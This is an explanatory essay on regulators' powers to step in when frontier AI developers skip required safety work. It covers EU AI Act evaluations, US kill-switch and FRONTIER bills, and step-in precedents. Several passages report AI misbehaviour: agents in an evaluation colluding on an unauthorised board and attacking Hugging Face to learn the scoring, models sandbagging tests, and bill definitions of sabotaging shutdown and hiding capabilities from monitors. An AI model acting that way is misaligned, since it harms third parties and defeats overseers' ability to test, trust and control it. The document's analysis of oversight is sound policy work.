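# When a regulator may do the safety work an AI developer has left undone

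## What it means for a regulator to step in

A step-in power is a legal power for a regulator to do a task that a regulated firm had a duty to do but has not done, or to hire somebody else to do it. The regulator normally bills the firm. Such powers are old. For example, a city may take down a dangerous wall that the owner has left standing, and charge the owner for the work. Step-in powers matter for artificial intelligence because legislatures have begun to require specific safety work from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a developer may fail to do it.

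The law requires Tarn, an invented AI developer, to test each new model for dangerous cyber capabilities (roughly, whether the model can find flaws in other people's software and break in through them with little human help) and to send the results to a regulator by 1 March. It is now April, and no results have arrived for a model that several million people use every day. Nobody outside Tarn knows whether the model is dangerous, and quite possibly nobody inside does either.

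The regulator could order Tarn to run the test by a new date. Few options would work better if Tarn obeys, since the people who built the model can probably test it fastest. But if Tarn does not obey, it will have broken two duties and the regulator will still have no test result.

The regulator could fine Tarn, which would make delay more expensive, but the test would still not be run unless Tarn gave way. A fine puts less pressure on a larger firm. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, penalties would reach $2 million a day, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A developer at the bill's threshold of $500 million a year in revenue from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, less than the penalty. A developer that earns $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day and could treat the same penalty as a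 running cost.

Unlike the other tools, a stop order (an order to suspend, restrict or withdraw the model) would quickly cut the public's exposure. It would also affect everyone whose work depends on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that their workflows "could be disrupted overnight". Suspending the model until the test results arrive would give Tarn a strong reason to run the test, but the suspension alone would not show whether the model was dangerous.

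A step-in power lets the regulator send in testers to get the missing result, whether or not Tarn is willing to produce it. But the model stays in use while they work, so the public is exposed to the risk for some weeks longer. If the result is bad, the regulator knows what to deal with next, but the problem still has to be fixed. The testers also need Tarn's model, which is stored on computers that Tarn controls.

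### Substitute performance, step by step

Lawyers call the testers' work substitute performance, which means that someone else does a task, usually at the expense of the person who owed it. Article 41 of Switzerland's Administrative Procedure Act of 1968, the country's general statute on how public authorities act, allows an authority to enforce a ruling this way, using either its own staff or a third party acting on its instructions (WIPO's English copy of the *Administrative Procedure Act*). The German term is *Ersatzvornahme* (droit-bilingue.ch, *Federal Act of 20 December 1968 on Administrative Procedure*).

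Applied to Tarn, the usual sequence would run like this:

1. Tarn has a duty, and the duty is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether Tarn has met it.
2. Tarn fails to meet it. Here the deadline passes without results.
3. The regulator warns Tarn that it will otherwise bring in someone else at Tarn's expense.
4. Tarn gets a cure period, a stretch of time in which it can still do the work itself. The Swiss statute requires a "suitable period" and gives no number of days.
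5. The regulator's staff, or a contractor, run the test.
6. The regulator bills Tarn. Swiss authorities must fix the costs in a separate ruling, and since the Act opens rulings to appeal, the firm can dispute the amount.
7. The regulator hands the task back, and Tarn is again responsible for doing it.

A Swiss authority may skip the warning and the cure period if delay would be risky, but it may never use a harsher measure than the circumstances require.

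The Swiss article leaves out the last step, and it can do so because a job like demolishing a wall ends when the wall is down. A single overdue test also ends, once the results are in. But some of an AI developer's duties, such as guarding its models against theft, never end. If a regulator takes over one of these, somebody has to decide when the developer is fit to resume it. The infrastructure contract is a better model for that problem, and the phrase "step in" is also most common there.

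### Step-in clauses in infrastructure contracts

In a public-private partnership (PPP), a public authority signs a long contract with a private company to build or run something like a toll road, a hospital or a prison. If the company fails, both its lender and the authority have reason to act. InsiderPH's *The ‘silent partners’* (2026), a commentary on PPP financing in the Philippines, describes the lender's right to appoint a new operator or, in extreme cases, take temporary control of the project company. The authority has reason to act because it still has to keep the prison secure or the road open.

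The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) describes the authority's right to take the company's place for a limited time to fix a serious problem without ending the contract. Its sample clause covers emergencies, serious risks to health, safety, property or the environment, tasks that the authority has a statutory duty to see done, and other matters of overriding public interest. The authority should expect to use the right only if it reasonably believes that the action is essential and that it, or someone it appoints, is better placed to act than the company.

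The contract includes most of the Swiss sequence. If the company is in breach, the authority should, if feasible, first notify it and let the ordinary remedy procedure run. Once the authority has stepped in, the company must give it access and staff and must not obstruct it. The company bears the cost if its own breach, or a risk it had agreed to carry, caused the problem. Otherwise the authority pays its own costs and compensates the company. Dutch contracts let the authority recover its costs plus a surcharge, while some French ones cap what the company owes, for example at 15% of the project price. To step out, the authority gives notice (at least five business days in the sample clause), and the company resumes its obligations.

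HMP Birmingham, an English prison run under contract by the security company G4S, went through nearly all of this. By 2018 officials had serious concerns about safety there, while G4S believed it was improving the prison. An official told a UK Parliament committee that independent monitors agreed it was improving, but thought the improvement too little and too slow. Officials tried to work out an improvement plan with G4S, and meanwhile placed the man who later became governor in the team managing the contract, to be ready if the plan failed.

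On 20 August 2018 the Ministry of Justice announced that the state prison service had taken over Birmingham prison for an initial six months, under the Criminal Justice Act 1991 and the contract. The service put in a new governor and 30 extra officers and cut the prison's capacity by 300 places. Ministers would hand the prison back once they were satisfied with its progress. In the written answer *Birmingham Prison*, the prisons minister corrected a questioner who assumed that the contract was over, explaining that the government was exercising a right under it (Stewart, 2018).

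Ministers never returned the prison to G4S. In February 2019 they extended the step-in, and in April the government and G4S agreed to end the contract early. G4S paid £9.9 million, which according to *Birmingham prison contract ended* (2019) covered the additional cost of the step-in and some essential maintenance.

The claim that the prison improved comes from the government's own announcements, so it deserves some caution. The payment is firmer evidence that a state can do a company's work and recover the cost. Birmingham was easier than Tarn would be, though, because G4S accepted that it could not make enough progress without help, and the government already employed people who ran prisons. The World Bank warns that step-in rights may not suit a project at all if the authority lacks the expertise and cannot find qualified contractors. In that case it suggests narrower rights, such as taking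 out the insurance that the company neglected to buy and deducting the premium from what the company is due. Tarn's overdue test is closer in scale to buying insurance than to running a prison, but it takes much rarer skills.

### Inspection, nationalisation and orders

Stepping in is different from inspection, though the two are easily confused. An inspector looks at what the firm has done and leaves the firm's duty unchanged. In public-private partnership (PPP) contracts, the authority's right to visit and make spot checks is separate from its right to step in, although the checks may give early notice of trouble.

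In AI, checking a developer's work is harder to distinguish from doing it, because the work the developer owes is often itself a check. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies, if the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, based on the text as of 27 July 2026, still describes the power in those terms. An expert working under Article 92 could run the same test as a contractor standing in for Tarn. But the expert would be gathering evidence for the regulator, and Tarn would still owe its own test afterwards, whereas the contractor would be doing the test Tarn owed, on Tarn's account.

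Nationalisation goes further than a step-in, because the state takes the firm or its assets and keeps them. In the World Bank's sample contract, a company whose shares or assets the government nationalises is entitled to compensation, whereas a company whose breach led to a step-in must reimburse the authority's costs. G4S lost its contract to run Birmingham prison but went on running other prisons. A developer could still fairly argue that a temporary measure became permanent in that case.

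When a regulator issues an order, the firm still has to do the work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* explains that under the AI Act the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, all of which the provider must do itself. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a similar power in the American bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown using controls that the developer must maintain, but officials would not operate them. The difference between ordering and stepping in is not always clear in practice, because in some countries an authority that has stepped into a public-private partnership contract can direct the company's own staff to perform under its instructions.

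### What developers owe

Tarn's test is one item in a longer list, and the list needs a few technical terms.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model does its job well. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests. So a developer has good reason to be nervous about giving testers access to the weights, even testers sent by a regulator.

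An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To test cyber capabilities, for example, testers might put the model in a sealed-off network with deliberately flawed software and count how often it breaks in. The result depends on the set-up, such as how much time the model has, which tools it can use and whether its safeguards are on, so two competent teams can get different numbers from the same model.

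A mitigation is a change that lowers a known risk. The developer can change the model, by training it further to refuse certain requests, or change how it runs the model, by filtering what users ask or limiting access to customers it has vetted.

With those terms, the main safety obligations in current AI laws and bills are short to state:

- A risk framework is a document in which the developer sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In the EU it forms part of the code of practice, and developers may rely on such codes to show that they comply, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu provides.
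- Evaluation, with mitigation of the risks it uncovers, is a duty under Article 55 of the AI Act for providers of the models with the most far-reaching risks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out.
- An outside audit brings in an independent body to assess the developer's practices; under the proposed US Frontier Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the government would license these bodies.
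- An incident report tells the authorities that something has gone seriously wrong, within 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act.
- Security means protecting the weights, and the machines that hold them, against theft and tampering.
- The ability to shut down means that the developer keeps working controls with which it can slow or stop its model. Besides the federal bill, California's governor has taken up the idea, as Chen reported in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (2026).

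A regulator that wanted to run Tarn's test for it would first have to find a law that allows this. The harder questions are whether outsiders could run the test and get an answer as good as Tarn's, and whether they could do equally good work on a risk framework or a shutdown control. It is also unclear whether it matters if Tarn refused, ran late, or honestly believed that an earlier test was enough. Other open questions are how long the regulator must wait after its warning, and whether Tarn may go to court before the testers arrive or only after they have left.

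If the testers go in, they will be working on Tarn's machines, close to the weights. Somebody has to choose them, and they could be civil servants, a licensed auditor, or perhaps a rival's former staff. Somebody also has to pay them, and to take responsibility if they leak the weights or declare a dangerous model safe. For some failures, the regulator may do better to have the model switched off than to have the missing work done.

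## What AI law now allows when safety work is missing

Among current AI laws, the EU's AI Act probably comes closest to what a regulator would need in Tarn's case. The European Commission can have a model tested without showing that the provider refused to do anything. But if the test reveals a danger, the Commission can only request that the provider fix it.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Two bills in the House of Representatives would let officials order a developer to restrict or shut down a model, but neither clearly lets them do safety work the developer has skipped.

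### The European Union

Suppose Tarn offers its model in the EU. The Commission would probably begin by requesting documents and information from Tarn under Article 91 of the AI Act. Tarn has no test results to send, so the Commission could not tell from its reply whether Tarn had met its duties. Article 92 would then allow the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives.

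Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 92, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before the Commission requests access to the model. The request must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access.

The AI Office does not have to find out why the information is insufficient, so it makes no difference whether Tarn refused, ran late or made an honest mistake. The AI Office may also evaluate the models with the most far-reaching risks to investigate those risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This power does not depend on a gap in the information, so Tarn could have to admit the testers even if it had filed everything on time.

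The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August 2026, governs what the testers could access. The Commission may ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which ordinary business customers use to send requests to a model and receive answers, usually with the provider's filters in between. It may also ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may ask for everything that the provider's own employees can access. With the weights, testers could run Tarn's model without its filters and learn roughly what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

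The Commission may also ask for access to inspect and modify the "system state" while testers interact with the model. The regulation does not define the term. Testers might, for example, pause the model halfway through a simulated break-in, change what it has stored about the task, and see whether it behaves differently.

This does not seem to permit testers to repair a model. Their access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, and they modify the model during their own interaction with it. If they found that a stricter filter stopped the break-ins, they could report that to the Commission, but the regulation does not authorise them to install the filter in the public version.

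Some of the rules deal with less obvious kinds of obstruction. A provider might grant access but make it so slow that a test with thousands of attempts would take months, so the Commission may set minimum levels of speed and capacity. It may also make the provider switch off logs of the testers' activity, because the provider might use them to work out what the test was and tune its model to pass.

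The Commission can find its experts through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or by ordinary procurement. It must consider their ties to AI providers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Tarn could object in writing that an expert lacked the required independence or skill, but it would have no veto.

This gives the Commission the test result it lacks, which is the main thing a step-in power would achieve. It still falls short of substitute performance, because Tarn's own duty remains and neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation lets the Commission bill Tarn for the evaluation. The Commission also depends on Tarn to provide access. If Tarn refused, the Commission could fine it, but neither text authorises officials to enter a data centre and copy the weights.

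#### When the test finds a danger

Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. If the provider later breaks them, or if the requested measures do not work, the Commission may reopen proceedings. Those proceedings can lead at most to a fine, which does not lower the risk.

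In urgent cases the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider must appear, before a full inquiry, to have infringed the Act (a prima facie finding). The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market. The wording leaves room for other measures, perhaps including a temporary safeguard, but the provider would still have to carry out the order.

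The interim power may also be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the AI Act that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings about fines. A provider could argue that a power to keep a model off the market is more than a procedural detail.

The Commission must show fault before it can fine a provider. Under Article 101, as adopted in 2024, it may impose a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider "intentionally or negligently" breached its duties under the Act, withheld information or access, or failed to take a measure that the Commission requested. Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to prove that a refusal was deliberate.

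The timing also helps the regulator, because the Commission may use its evaluation powers before it opens proceedings about a fine. Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider must have at least 21 days to answer them. In Tarn's case, the testers could have finished before anybody had to decide whose fault the missing result was.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is mainly about one safety obligation, the ability to shut a model down. Besides the $500 million revenue threshold, it covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Under rules from the Secretary of Homeland Security, a company would have to keep controls that can stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely.

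The Secretary could order a company to use those controls only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and a system pursuing goals that neither its developer nor its operator intended. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The definition excludes events during structured testing.

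The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the weights and the system's operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials' own work begins only after that and consists of verifying the company's claim by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

Tarn's missing test would not be a covered incident, so the Secretary could not issue an emergency order until the model had done something serious. The bill does require some controls. If a company never built them, the Secretary could impose a penalty and ask the Attorney General to sue, but officials could not build the controls themselves. The company might then receive an emergency order that it had no reliable way to obey.

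The maximum penalty is $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger penalty would be hard to treat as a running cost. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, it would be nearly three-quarters of daily revenue.

The company's fault affects only the amount of the penalty. In setting that amount, the Secretary must consider how culpable the company was, whether it made good-faith efforts to comply, and other matters such as earlier violations. A trivial violation, or one caused by a technical defect, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery.

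The bill had not become law by December 2026. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, plans to press for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending proposals. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Lieu would have to reintroduce it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, covers much more of developers' required safety work and requires more of larger developers. All developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending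 over three years would have to retain an independent verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety work continuously.

The bill does not let the government appoint a verifier for a developer that retains none. Section 5 instead provides for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and for an injunction, a court order to comply. Neither depends on the developer's state of mind. At $1 million a day, a developer just above the revenue threshold would pay about a fifth of its revenue.

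One clause in section 5 comes closer to a step-in power. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, may at any time require a developer in the top tier to obtain an extra assessment, or require "a licensed IVO" (independent verification organization, the bill's name for a verifier) to prepare and submit one. Elsewhere the bill refers to a verifier "retained" by the developer, but this clause does not use that word. The government could therefore argue that the Under Secretary may send any licensed verifier to a developer that has hired none, and that the developer must give it access.

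The surrounding text makes that reading doubtful. The Under Secretary may use the clause to check earlier findings, to see whether the developer has made recommended corrections, or to monitor significant changes in risk. The first two uses make sense only if a verifier has already examined the developer. The bill also omits details that an appointment would need, such as who chooses the verifier and who pays. If Congress wants the Under Secretary to have a power of appointment, it would do better to write that power into the bill explicitly.

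An injunction might eventually lead to substitute performance. Under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a judgment requires a party to do a specific act and the party fails to do it in time, the court may have someone else do it at that party's expense. Hiring a verifier could plausibly count as such an act. But the government would first have to win its case and then wait for the developer to disobey the judgment.

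Even a verifier who gained access would not necessarily run Tarn's test. In an assessment under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier reviews whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are adequate. The verifier could report that a cyber evaluation was missing and recommend one. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would have seven more to say whether that was enough. The bill does not provide for anyone else to do the work if the verifier says it was not enough.

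Officials also could not easily run the test themselves. They may see a verifier's full report and supporting materials on request, but the bill does not give them the kind of access to models that the European Commission has.

#### Emergency orders

Section 8 allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, that means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

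The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent to allow it. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

Missing safety work does not trigger an order, and it could even make one harder to justify, because the developer may never have produced the result that would prove the danger. If Tarn has not tested its model for cyber capabilities, the Secretary needs evidence from another source, perhaps a verifier, an incident or a rival's research. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but smaller developers do not have to retain a verifier.

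An emergency order can push a developer to mitigate a risk without requiring it to. The Secretary may make a restriction depend on whether particular safeguards are present, so an order could in effect allow Tarn to offer its model only with a certain filter switched on. If a corrective action could remove the imminent risk, the order must describe it. Tarn could then install the filter or keep the model offline, but officials could not install the filter for Tarn.

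Another clause might stop agencies from doing this work under a different law. No federal official, including the President, could suspend, restrict, condition or otherwise limit a developer's use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except under section 8 or a law that expressly refers to it. An agency that altered a model to make it safer would arguably be limiting the developer's use of it. On that reading, Congress would have to amend section 8, or refer to it in another law, before any agency could step in to reduce these risks.

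Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, whatever the reason. Each wilful violation could also carry criminal penalties of up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

#### Where the bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. On 19 November she released a new outline but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

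The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan may depend less on Republican votes in the next Congress. A bill would still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The clauses on verifiers and emergency orders could change before a vote.

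### The Senate and the states

Senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. According to the description of the draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws. The power to block models would be another stop order. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election.

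California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large developers to publish a risk framework and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general enforces it by suing for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general will also enforce the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, by suing for penalties. Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in 2026.

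A state could in principle go further and let its regulator send in testers, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably prevent that. It bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including outside evaluation of models and access to their weights for that purpose. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, which might include a state step-in power. Anyone who wants such a power in the United States therefore has reason to watch the dispute over state law at least as closely as the clauses on verifiers.

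### Mitigation at the developer's cost

Neither the EU rules nor the two House bills let an authority change a developer's model to make it safer and then charge the developer. Crowell & Moring's survey describes no other proposal that would do so, though it could have missed a clause in a long bill. Most of the proposals it covers take a different approach. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. A bill that Ro Khanna plans would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until guardrails are in place.

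Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act is more relevant to Tarn's test. It would create a process for testing and verifying AI models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. This could give the government some of the methods and staff it would need to run an evaluation that a developer had failed to do. Congress would still have to authorise officials to act in the developer's place and to charge the developer for the work.

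| Instrument and status in December 2026 | What the authority may do itself | What it may only order or request | Trigger | Whether fault matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101, with Implementing Regulation 2026/1755: in force | Evaluate the model, with its own staff or appointed experts | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall; interim measures in urgent cases | For evaluation, insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate; for requested mitigation, serious concern after an evaluation; for interim measures, urgency and an apparent infringement | Not for evaluation; a fine requires intent or negligence |
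| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917): not enacted | Verify that the company has obeyed an order | Slowdown, restriction or shutdown | A covered incident | Only for the size of the penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), section 5, July text: not enacted, under revision | License verifiers; possibly direct one to assess a developer | An extra assessment | A need to check findings, corrections or changes in risk | Not for the civil penalty or injunction |
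| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), section 8, July text: not enacted, under revision | Prepare a technical assessment, without guaranteed access to the model | Suspension or restriction, which may depend on safeguards | An imminent catastrophic risk | Only for the criminal penalty |

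## Which safety tasks someone else can do

A legislature that wanted to add a step-in power to AI law would have to choose which tasks the power covers. The general test in German law is that an authority may hire someone else to do an overdue act only if someone else is able to do it. This test rules out some of the safety work that AI developers owe and raises difficult questions about much of the rest.

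### The German rule

Section 10 of Germany's federal Administrative Enforcement Act (*Verwaltungs-Vollstreckungsgesetz*, or VwVG) allows substitute performance only of a *vertretbare Handlung*, a replaceable act. Taking down a dangerous wall is replaceable because any competent builder can do it.

Telling the authority something that only the firm knows is not a replaceable act. For such acts, section 11 lets the authority demand a penalty payment of up to €25,000, as long as the act depends only on the firm's will, according to the legal publisher Haufe. The payment is meant to make the firm act, not to punish it, so demanding it from a firm that could not comply would be pointless. An authority may also demand it for a replaceable act if hiring someone else to do the work is impracticable, especially if the firm could not afford the bill.

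Section 12 of the *Verwaltungs-Vollstreckungsgesetz*, as published by Lexmea, applies when neither method works or both are impracticable. The authority may then force the firm to act, or do the act itself. It may also force the firm to tolerate something, such as the presence of testers.

Germany's states have their own rules on substitute performance. In Baden-Württemberg, as in Switzerland, the authority may use its own staff or a contractor, according to teaching material from Universität Heidelberg. Article 32 of Bavaria's *VwZVG* (Gesetze Bayern) allows substitute performance only if a penalty payment is unlikely to succeed. That condition would usually be met for a large frontier developer, which could treat the payment as a running cost.

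The Code of Civil Procedure makes the same distinction for private creditors who have won a judgment. Under section 887, the court can authorise the creditor to have a replaceable act done at the debtor's cost. Under section 888, it can use penalty payments or detention to pressure a debtor who owes any other act. *Zwangsvollstreckungsrecht* (Schuschke, 2011), a lecture by a retired presiding judge, defines an act as replaceable if anyone else could do it in the debtor's place with the same legal and economic result. His example is the repair of defective work under an ordinary contract. Painting a portrait would presumably not be replaceable if it had to be by a particular painter.

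Hiring a contractor at the debtor's expense makes sense for both sides only when the contractor can produce the same result. The creditor then gets what it was owed, and nobody has to coerce the debtor. Otherwise, the creditor would get a poor imitation and the debtor would have to pay for it.

For Tarn, the legal half of the definition means that the outsider's work would count as the work Tarn owed. The economic half means, roughly, that it would be just as useful to the regulator and the public. The right comparison is with the work the law requires, which may be less than the best Tarn could do. If Tarn owes a competent cyber test and a contractor can run one, it matters little that Tarn's engineers might have run a slightly better one.

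### Evaluation and audit

Outsiders already evaluate frontier models, usually by agreement with the developer. How much they can find out depends on their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three kinds.

With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. They may also get a version without safety training. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Without running the same task hundreds of times, testers can then estimate how likely the model is to take a dangerous step. They may also be able to train the model further on their own data, which helps show what it could do if someone removed its refusals.

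White-box access lets testers examine and change the model's internal states. This can expose behaviour that ordinary questions miss, such as a backdoor, which appears only in response to a particular trigger.

Outside evaluators have often had much less time and access than they needed. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. They also report that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements that gave evaluators more time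 or access.

These limits matter more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a contractor gets Tarn's model to break into a realistic test network, deeper access is unlikely to change the conclusion. If the model fails, the contractor may have used the wrong tools or stopped too soon, or the model may have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, acknowledged this problem in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, saying that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (quoted in Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, recommends that evaluators get versions of a model both with and without its safeguards, since testing only the public version may not reveal what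 the model can do.

Developers chose most of these limits, and a regulator with a legal right of access could remove them. The contractor could therefore probably replace Tarn's cyber test if it had deep access, about a month, and enough computing power to run the model many thousands of times. It would also need some internal material from Tarn, including earlier test results and the software that lets the model use tools. Tarn's staff would still know the model better, but would also have more reason to hope for a good result.

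An audit is easier for someone else to take on, because the law already expects an outsider to do it. Tarn only has to hire the auditor and cooperate, and a regulator could do the hiring. The auditor needs records and interviews more than computing power, but some of the information can come only from Tarn. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An auditor who cannot see the internal results has to take such an assurance on trust.

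### Incident investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack.

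METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. The initial agreement allowed only two days on site, and the investigators had about 285 transcripts at that point. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set after they pointed out gaps. METR estimated that by the end they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the relevant week.

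The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so AI agents did much of the analysis. The agents made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

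OpenAI also set limits that matter if a regulator steps in. The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems directly. They also could not query the main model behind the attack, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

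METR's investigation covered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and the reasons they gave for it. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how to prevent it, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how far the intruders had got.

A small outside team can reconstruct a very complicated incident quickly if the developer cooperates. It is less clear that an outsider could explain the cause, which might require the training data, earlier versions of the model and the computing power to repeat parts of its training. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations into such causes. METR's own investigation did not try to explain the cause.

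A hostile developer would make even the reconstruction harder. OpenAI had invited METR, which acknowledged that not wanting to discourage future invitations had influenced some decisions about the report. A regulator's investigator would not need an invitation, but would probably get less help from the developer's staff.

The duty to report an incident in the first place is different, because nobody else can report it if only Tarn knows that its model has done something dangerous. This duty is close to the duty to give information, which is Haufe's example of an act that calls for a penalty payment.

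### Warnings, monitoring and security

A regulator that has the facts can publish a warning without access to the model. The public may well trust that warning more than one from Tarn. To reach particular customers, though, the regulator would need Tarn's contact list or a notice inside Tarn's product. And if the law requires Tarn to disclose what it knew and when, an announcement by the regulator would not count as that disclosure.

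Monitoring use means watching customers' use of the model for signs of misuse, such as an account that keeps asking for help breaking into networks. An outsider could supply the software and the analysts, but would need a continuous feed of users' conversations, which raises privacy problems, and enough computing power to keep up with it. The outsider would also need Tarn's records to tell a criminal from a security researcher who is testing a client's network with permission.

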